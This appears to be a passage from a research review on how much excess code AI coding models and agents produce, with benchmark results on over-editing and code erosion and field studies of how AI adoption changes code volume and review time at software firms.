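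The result is also less certain for professionals. When Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked only at the developers and researchers, the estimated effect was about the same size, but with so few people it could have been due to chance. The experiment tested memory and understanding straight after the work, when both should be at their best, and not weeks or months later. Martin-Lopez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 people, which found no consistent sign that code written with AI was harder for other developers to maintain. So the main problem may be the author's weaker grasp of the code rather than anything in the code that would slow down a new reader.

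A weaker grasp of the code matters more when the author is also the reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, it reports, this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. But it also reports that for about 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task.

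## How much extra code AI models write in controlled tests

Shortening AI-written code can save a team effort only if the code is longer than it needs to be. This is hard to judge in ordinary projects because nobody knows how short a correct version could be. Researchers therefore either insert a bug themselves, so that they know the smallest fix, or have many models build the same program.

AI models don't always write more code than people do. In a study by Improta and colleagues, functions that models wrote from scratch were about half as long as the human versions. The evidence of extra code comes mainly from tests in which a model changes existing code.

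### Repairs with a known smallest fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied over-editing, which means changing more code than a repair requires. They took 400 Python functions, averaging about ten lines, and planted one or two small faults in each, such as replacing "<" with "<=" or shifting a list index by one. They kept a faulty function only if it failed its tests. The smallest fix undoes the planted change. It never affects more than two lines, and in half of the functions it alters a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

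The main measure is excess edit distance. The distance d between two versions of a function is the fewest tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the longer version's token count.

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(smallest fix, faulty code)

Suppose a faulty function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model replaces ten tokens and adds 50, giving a 150-token version with a distance of 60/150, or 0.40. The excess is the difference between the two distances, 0.39. A repair as small as the known fix has an excess of zero. Zhu and colleagues measured the excess only for repairs that passed the tests.

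Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function with an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing one line. Each model tried five times. Across the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

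Most repairs were much smaller than that. In a larger set of 8,195 successful repairs by five models, about a third were no bigger than the smallest fix, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 6% had an excess of 0.5 or more.

Excess edit distance also seems to reflect what reviewers care about. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it had the lower excess edit distance in 95% of cases, but less added cognitive complexity in only 73%. The developers gave opinions rather than doing timed reviews, so the result doesn't show how much time a smaller repair saves or whether reviewers catch more faults in it.

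### Asking for smaller repairs

The basic request in these tests ended "Fix and complete my function." When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting they tried.

| Model | Functions fixed, basic request | Functions fixed, asked to preserve code | Excess, basic request | Excess, asked to preserve code |
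|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 91% | 93% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3, high effort | 86% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 82% | 83% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 71% | 79% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Average of all 50 | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The extra instruction cut the average excess by a third and the added cognitive complexity by 27%. It also raised the share of functions fixed by 2.3 percentage points, so a team that uses AI for repairs has little reason not to ask for small changes.

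The test favours models that change little, though, because every function was correct before the researchers added a bug, so any code a model left alone was probably right. Real code may have other faults near the bug, and a model told to preserve existing code might leave them in place. The basic request may also have encouraged extra code, since it asked models to "complete" functions that were already complete. A plain request to fix the bug might produce smaller repairs even without an instruction to preserve the code.

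Stricter instructions can cut the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the request to preserve code lowered the excess from 0.12 to 0.07, and a limit of three changed lines lowered it to 0.02. The model fixed about 79% of the functions with the three-line limit, the same as with no instruction. This limit suits a local repair but could block a fix that needs ten lines.

Using a bigger model or more reasoning is a less reliable way to reduce extra code. In one family of Qwen models, larger versions generally fixed more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion. Extra reasoning made some models' edits smaller and others' larger.

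### Training for smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce the excess by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored 0.1 minus its excess. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one.

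They tested the trained models on kinds of fault that had not appeared in training.

| What the training rewarded | Functions fixed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Passing the tests with a small edit | 78.2% | 0.050 |

This suggests one reason models over-edit. If training rewards code only for passing tests, a 60-line repair gets the same reward as a one-line repair.

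Training the model to copy example repairs worked much worse than reinforcement learning. The model fixed 93% of functions with familiar kinds of fault but only 46% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 33% to 18%. With reinforcement learning, that score stayed at about 33%.

The reinforcement-trained model also made smaller edits when it tried to fix real bugs in Java programs, where its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. It fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training, so this is weak evidence about how the method would affect a strong model.

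### What the extra code does

Some extra code might prevent a fault, so not all of it is waste. Zhu and colleagues took the 530 successful repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 and sorted them by what the model had done. One repair could fall into several categories.

| What the model did | Share of the largest repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64% |
| Solved the task again in a different way | 63% |
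| Changed the function's outputs or side effects | 35% |
| Added features, such as more detailed plots | 24% |
| Added backup data or resources | 3% |

GPT-5.5 assigned these labels. It and four other models mostly agreed when they labelled a sample of repairs, but they agreed less on whether a repair had changed the function's outputs.

Input checks are the extra code most likely to be useful. In the Chromium OS study by Paul and colleagues, missing or faulty input checks were among the flaws that reviewers most often overlooked, so a model that adds these checks unasked may prevent faults that reviewers would miss. At the earlier rates of 200 lines and $100 an hour, 60 extra lines take 18 minutes and cost $30 to read. If a missed fault costs $2,000, the lines pay for themselves if they prevent at least one such fault in every 67 repairs. That seems possible for a function that handles data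 from untrusted sources, but unlikely for an internal function whose callers have already checked the data.

Some checks hide faults. For example, a repair that masks missing values lets the program continue with incomplete data, when it might have been better to stop so that someone could find out why the values were missing.

Changes to a function's output are even riskier. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that recorded processor use and also changed its output file from one record per line to a single list. The repair passed the tests, but any other program that read the file line by line would have stopped working. In the cost model, an edit like this raises both F, the number of faults, and N, the amount to read.

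Zhu and colleagues argue that none of GPT-5.4's 60 lines were required, since the one-line fix passed the same five tests. But five tests can't cover everything a function's users need. One person checked 100 of the larger repairs by hand and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and four were unclear. A team that wants the extra checks can ask for them in a separate change, so the reviewer sees the one-line fix by itself.

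Tests that use short functions also leave out much of what maintainers judge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote based on their own projects, along with what a change must do before they would merge it. Some tasks limit which files a model may touch, how many lines it may change or how much the code may grow. A change that breaks a mandatory rule scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 52% on the full set and 13% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores also cover correctness, tests and style, so they don't show how often the problem was too much code.

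### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model has to build on its own earlier work, which a single repair can't show. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the model first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At later checkpoints, the model must extend the tool to handle other programming languages, search by code structure and fix what it finds.

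At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversation. The requirements describe what the program must do and leave the design to the agent, which never sees the grading tests. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will therefore have more to rewrite when later checkpoints add the other languages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are repetitive or wasteful:

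verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines of code

A line that meets both criteria counts only once. The patterns come from 137 rules, which Orlanski and colleagues based on verbose code they had observed, general good practice and complaints on social media.

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass, which combines cyclomatic complexity and size:

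mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Here is the calculation for a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass | Complexity above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 | No |
| C | 6 | 100 | 6 × 10 = 60 | No |
| Total | | 225 | 200 | |

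Only function A is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. The sharp threshold can exaggerate small changes. If a programmer removed two decisions from A, its complexity would be 10 and erosion would drop to zero. Harmless extra code also improves the score, a weakness erosion shares with vulnerability density. Ten more functions like B would add 250 lines to read and cut erosion to 0.30.

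Verbosity also doesn't measure the share of code that a team could delete. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists a rule against looping through a list by position when Python has a neater way to do it. Rewriting such a loop may not save any lines. Merging two identical 50-line blocks saves at most about 50 lines, even if the metric counts all 100.

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on all the problems. No model got through every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

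In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines at the first checkpoint to 240 at the eighth, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had stopped using Python's standard tool for reading command-line options and instead handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. A short shared function could have replaced these branches, so they are easier to call waste than an input check would be. Without that function, a reviewer would have to read the same logic seven times.

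The agents' longer programs still lacked some necessary checks. The share of error-handling tests passed fell from 80% at the start of a problem to 62% at the end.

Neither metric gives the total number of lines, which the cost model needs. In a blog post about GPT-5.4, Orlanski lists 1,645 lines of code for GPT-5.1 Codex on the benchmark and almost twice as many, 3,208, for GPT-5.2. The pass rate rose only from 59% to 63%, although some of the extra code may have gone into features the older model never got working. Total lines may also be the more useful measure, since their correlation with the cost of the agent's next checkpoint was 0.50, compared with 0.17 for erosion.

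### Agent code and human code

Human code also gets messier as it grows. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues calculated both metrics for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 versions from each project's history.

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |

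Agent code was 2.3 times as verbose as human code and twice as eroded, but the direction of change was more similar. Verbosity rose in 68% of human projects, compared with 75.5% for agents, and erosion rose in 53% of human projects.

The comparison of averages is more reliable than the comparison of growth rates, because a step means something different for each group. For an agent, a step adds a major feature to a small new program. For a human project, it runs from one sampled version to the next, often in a much larger program where any single change has little effect on the average. The human projects had also survived long enough to be sampled, and other people had probably reviewed much of their code. No one reviewed the agents' code, and their instructions were only to solve the problem. Some of the rules were based on habits seen in AI code, which makes them more likely to flag it.

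A high score can be deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers was one of the most verbose human projects, at 0.45, because it keeps a separate, largely repeated file for each type of AI model so that a reader can follow one file without opening the others.

### Prompts for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested a prompt that told agents to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, unusual defensive checks and trivial helper functions. The table compares this prompt with the basic instruction to solve the problem.

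| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

According to the paper's abstract, prompts reduce initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, but the main text gives a maximum of 62% for initial erosion. Averaged over all checkpoints, as in the table, erosion fell by 34% to 57% and verbosity by 27% to 34%, so "up to a third" is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and only slightly more verbose.

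With the prompt, code started out cleaner but still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem. A team that relies on a prompt alone may therefore still need to clean up the code from time to time.

The extra running cost hardly matters. For GPT-5.5 it was 17 cents per checkpoint, the price of about six seconds of a $100-an-hour reviewer's time. The drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is more worrying, since it means 11 fewer working checkpoints out of 196. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the drop may be chance. Agents told to avoid unusual defensive checks may also have left out some that the hidden tests required.

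A second prompt told agents to plan first and tidy up afterwards. It reduced erosion less than the first prompt did, and it lowered the share of fully passed checkpoints by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first. By contrast, the request to preserve code in Zhu and colleagues' test improved correctness. Writing new code with fewer checks can be risky in a way that leaving correct code alone is not.

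### Newer models

Developers now use newer models than the ones in either paper. The newest models Zhu and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On their measure, OpenAI's models improved from 0.44 for GPT-5 to 0.30 for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, but Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard has SlopCodeBench results for several later models.

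| Model and reasoning effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 0.70 | 0.22 | 14.8% | $0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% | $4.17 |
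| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% | $7.91 |

Verbosity has fallen. The 15 models in the paper scored between 0.32 and 0.51, while GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort scored 0.16, below the human average of 0.19. Erosion has fallen much less. All of the newer models' runs score well above the human average of 0.34, and at medium effort they are about as eroded as the older models' runs. Newer models seem to repeat code less but still put too much logic into a few large functions.

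More reasoning effort helped both Astra and Opus 5.5. For Opus, extra high effort reduced erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and cost $3.18 more per checkpoint, about the price of two minutes of a reviewer's time. The extra cost would be worthwhile if the cleaner structure saved a reviewer more than two minutes per checkpoint, but the benchmark doesn't measure review time.

These comparisons are rough because the leaderboard doesn't show which prompt each run used, and its list of wasteful patterns has grown to 205 rules. But a longer list should raise verbosity scores, so this change is unlikely to explain the improvement.

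### How long the next developer takes

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find AI-written code harder to work with, which code metrics can't show. The two-part experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first part, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 other developers were each randomly assigned one of these solutions and extended it without AI.

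| Second developer's result | Built on AI-assisted code | Built on code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and drops when a file has problems such as complex functions and duplication. Developers who extended AI-assisted code more often made an already complex function worse (55% compared with 31%), but they also more often simplified one completely (20% compared with 9%).

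This trial is the best evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. The uncertainty range for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. With 75 people, the trial had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The developers also used tools from late 2024, mostly for code suggestions and chat, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent.

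The trial also provides little evidence about the cost of extra code, because most AI-assisted solutions weren't longer. According to the paper's summary table, the median developer added 123 lines with AI and 166 without (a sentence in the text reverses these figures). The average was much higher with AI, at 643 lines compared with 216, because four solutions added more than 2,000 lines each. The largest added 10,788, but about 90% of them were comments, tests and a styling library. Another added 3,094 lines and had the highest quality score in the first part of the experiment, but nobody completed an extension of it.

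## Code growth and review time after teams adopt AI tools

Controlled tests measure what a model writes before anyone edits or rejects it. In real projects, developers choose which tasks to give the AI, delete code they don't want and send weak changes back. Project records show how much extra code remains after these steps and how review time changes.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted it, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified adopters by searching GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and dated adoption from the first appearance of such a file. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that never added one but had the same main programming language and similar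 recent activity.

Projects that try new tools may already be growing faster than others, so a simple comparison after adoption would mislead. He et al. used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose projects that adopt Cursor go from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500, while the comparison projects go from 800 to 960. Adopters grew by 50% and the others by 20%, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 25% increase (1.5 / 1.2). This estimate is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups followed similar paths in the months before adoption.

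In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. The table gives the average effect over all the months after adoption.

| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, not statistically significant |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
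| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not statistically significant |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% |

The rise in warnings and complexity persisted after the burst of new lines ended. Code stays in a project until someone deletes it, so a team can spend years maintaining code it generated in a month.

Complexity may have slowed later work. The coefficients of a second model fitted by He and colleagues imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39% (the text of the paper gives 64.5%). A 41.6% rise in complexity would then reduce them by about 22%, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor. He and colleagues therefore suspect that many developers became frustrated with the tool and used it less. Projects were still producing more code in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration.

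### How much of the complexity is just more code

Total cognitive complexity is Campbell's score summed over the whole program, so it rises as a program grows, even if no function becomes harder to read. The number of warnings also rises as a program grows.

To address this, He and colleagues used a second model that tracks each project month by month and controls for its size. Size explained most of the variation. A project with 10% more lines had about 8.5% more complexity. With size controlled for, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%, and they concluded that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex.

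The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and subtracting the 9% from the 41.6% does not show how much of the increase came from more code rather than harder code. The second model also holds the previous month's complexity constant, so its 9% is an effect that could build up over several months. The paper lists lines of code among the controls for the first model too, so the 41.6% should already exclude some of the effect of size.

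He and colleagues also repeated the main analysis with two other statistical methods.

| Method | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Older standard method | +82.7% | +18.5% | +26.0% |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters, then averaged | +53.6% | −10.5%, not significant | −3.8%, not significant |

All three methods show that projects added more code, but the third shows no rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues note that the third method is imprecise here, because fewer than 100 projects adopted Cursor in many of the months, and that the older method can be biased when effects change over time. They still advise caution about the quality results. The increase in code complexity at a given size, which would matter most to a reviewer, is therefore the study's least certain finding.

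Most of these projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the data end in August 2025. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration files made at least 80% of the commits.

### Pull requests from agents and from people

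The studies of pull requests come closer to measuring what a reviewer sees. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in popular Python projects, agents added about as much code per changed file as people did (an average of 23.8 lines versus 23.0). Few changes from either group had high cyclomatic complexity.

Agents deleted fewer lines, however, averaging 16.6 per file compared with 25.5 for people. On average, an agent left a file about seven lines longer, while a person left it two or three lines shorter. Code bases could grow this way even if agents never wrote a long function. The difference in deleted lines was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that agents delete less.

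The stronger result concerns functions that repeat what the project can already do. An agent might write a function for formatting dates without noticing that the project already has one. If someone later fixes a fault in one copy, the other may still have it. Ordinary duplicate-finding tools often miss such copies because the code is worded differently. Huang and colleagues used an AI model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. They compared every new function in a pull request with every existing function in the project, leaving out functions that had only been moved or renamed, and scored the pull request by its closest match.

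Agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average, and people's scored 0.153. This difference fits the repetition that Orlanski and colleagues measured in agents' programs, but the data come from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI. The score also tends to rise with the number of new functions in a pull request, because each one is another chance of a close match. Agents may score higher partly because they add more functions at a time.

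Reviewers' comments were slightly more neutral or positive in tone on agents' pull requests than on people's. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, but we can't tell from a comment's tone what the reviewer noticed.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found less cause for concern. The study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and follows the merged ones for 90 days. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that also received pull requests from agents.

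| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 11.5% |

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. Agents as a group included a risky pattern, such as a password written directly into the code, in 2.9% of pull requests, compared with 4.6% for people. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%. On several measures, agents differed more from each other than they did from people, so a team may learn little about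 the agent it uses from a figure for "AI code" in general.

Developers chose which tasks to give each agent, so an agent that gets small, well-defined jobs will look good. The revert counts are also rough, because Kraishan searched the history of each pull request's most-changed file for commit messages that mention a revert. This method could count reverts of other changes to that file and would miss code that developers rewrote without mentioning a revert.

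Size also complicates the comparison. Claude Code's pull requests were several times longer than anyone else's, so they had more room for a risky pattern. Yet they needed the least follow-up work per changed line, with a median of 0.5 later commits per hundred lines compared with 5.3 for people. Multiplying each figure by that group's median length gives about 2.5 later commits for a Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a human one, which is nearly the same. Vulnerability density also makes large programs look better, because it divides the number of vulnerabilities by the program's size.

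Claude Code's pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan thinks their size is a plausible reason. But the data include only 459 Claude Code pull requests, and the review records cover 5% to 51% of each agent's pull requests and none of the human ones.

### From lines of code to releases

If people can't check and finish code as fast as AI tools produce it, a large rise in code should lead to a much smaller rise in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using internal Microsoft data to see when each one started using AI tools. It matches each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from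 the same week would have been less reliable, because many who appear not to use AI use it privately.

The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
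| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. Such a low value means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage with equal weights, which is a simplification, the model gives:

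output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Adding more code after that can bring the total gain to at most 26%, unless people also put in more effort or get more done per hour.

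Human effort in this model includes everything people do between writing code and releasing it, such as testing and deciding what to build. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long reviews took, so their results are consistent with a review bottleneck but do not prove one. Some of the gap between lines and releases may also come from experiments that nobody meant to release, so we can't conclude that each release now contains 13 times as much code (17.3 / 1.3).

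They had no direct measure of software quality either. They found that new apps became more common across four app marketplaces combined, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise.

### Review times at hundreds of firms

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026) measured review directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Like He and colleagues, they used a difference-in-differences design that relied on firms adopting AI tools at different times.

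Their results have changed as they have added data. Jellyfish summarised the first version, from January 2026, as showing faster coding at 500 companies but no significant rise in features shipped. The August version covered 718 firms and identified code review as the bottleneck for firms with coding agents, because reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often. A November version covers 655 firms and more than 720,000 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these figures from it:

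| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The rise in completed tasks is new since the August version, in which firms wrote about 30% more lines of code without completing significantly more tasks, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-generated summary, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

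Flat bug reports are good news, but they don't show that agents write code as sound as people's. Woodruff, who writes a newsletter arguing for simpler software, thinks agents may introduce more faults while reviewers catch more of them. Days before reading the paper, he had written that most teams faced with large amounts of AI code approve it without proper checks, and that their software breaks more often as a result. The paper led him to withdraw both claims, at least for firms like the ones studied. He also cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably better disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages.

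In terms of the cost model, these firms seem to have kept the harm from missed faults about level by spending more on inspection. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%. Hiring new reviewers would not quickly reduce the workload, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Firms seem to have good reason to rely on these people, since Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers familiar with the code give far more useful comments.

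### One company's pull requests, with size held constant

Hao He, who led the Cursor study, also worked on *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached this target in the tenth month, when its engineers merged 2.31 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025.

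Its engineers didn't do this by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. After the announcement, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the rest. At the earlier rates of 200 lines and $100 an hour, those 25 extra lines mean that a typical AI-labelled pull request takes about seven and a half minutes longer to read and costs about $12.50 more.

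Other sources agree that AI-written pull requests are longer, but not on how much longer.

| Source | Comparison | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | AI-assisted and other pull requests | 18% more code on average |
| He and colleagues, one company | AI-labelled and other pull requests | 66 and 41 lines (medians) |
| Kraishan | Five agents and people | 61 to 495 lines for agents, 52 for people (medians) |
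| Woodruff, from Chen and Stratton's figures | Firms after and without adoption | About 6% more lines per pull request |

The last figure is the 44% rise in lines divided by the 35.7% rise in pull requests (1.44 / 1.357). It is approximate because each rise is a separate estimate.

The company study comes closest to separating size from other causes of slow review. He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files. The AI-labelled ones still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and received about 9% more human comments.

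Size therefore doesn't explain the whole delay. He and colleagues attribute it to overloaded reviewers, but their own comparison makes that less convincing, because if reviewers were overloaded, they should have been slow with all of that month's pull requests, whether or not AI wrote them. Reviewers may have found the AI-written code harder to judge, or developers may have used AI for harder tasks. Poor code quality seems less likely, because it should have led to more rounds of review, and the number of rounds did not rise.

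The company as a whole was short of reviewers. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by having people read less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, with AI reviewers covering much of the gap, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

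Developers didn't revert changes more often as a result. Reverts miss many kinds of fault, though, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. Review time alone would have been a poor measure of oversight cost at this company, because a change that nobody reads takes no review time.

### Volume, size and quality

Three things could explain the longer reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms: more pull requests, longer ones, or code that takes more work per line. Total review work is the product of all three:

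review work = pull requests × lines per pull request × work per line

In the November figures, pull requests rose by 35.7%, lines per pull request by about 6%, and review labour by 43.4%. Total lines therefore rose by roughly 44% (1.357 × 1.06 = 1.44), which accounts for practically all of the extra labour, and work per line hardly changed. Most of the added work seems to come from the larger number of pull requests, and a little from their greater length.

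That conclusion depends on what the estimate of review labour captures, and other figures conflict with it. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, which would be odd if work per line had stayed the same. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request while the size of pull requests stayed about the same, which suggests that quality was the problem. It also reports that some firms had tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the increase.

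Time to approval is even harder to interpret than labour, because a change can spend most of that time waiting. Reviewers don't have to be fully busy for a queue to form. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random:

average days to approval = 1 / (reviews possible per day − pull requests per day)

Suppose a team can review ten pull requests a day and receives five, so approval takes 0.2 days on average. If it receives 35.7% more, or 6.8 a day, approval takes 0.31 days, an increase of about 56%. That matches the rise at Chen and Stratton's firms, even though the pull requests in the example don't change in size or quality. The match depends on starting with reviewers who are busy half the time. If they had been busy 70% of the time, approval would have taken six times as long after the same growth in pull requests.

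Under the same model, approval would have become 34% faster, rather than slower, if the team in the example had also raised its review capacity by 43.4%, in line with the extra labour. The slowdown would then need another explanation, such as lower quality.

Quality and volume are also hard to separate because weak pull requests add to the amount of review work. A reviewer who sends one back has to read it again, and everyone else in the queue waits longer. Long pull requests have a similar effect.

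No study has separated the effects of the number, size and quality of code changes on review time. A firm could do so by giving reviewers AI-written and human-written changes of the same length, unlabeled and in random order, and timing their reading. It could then vary the length of the changes and the number waiting.

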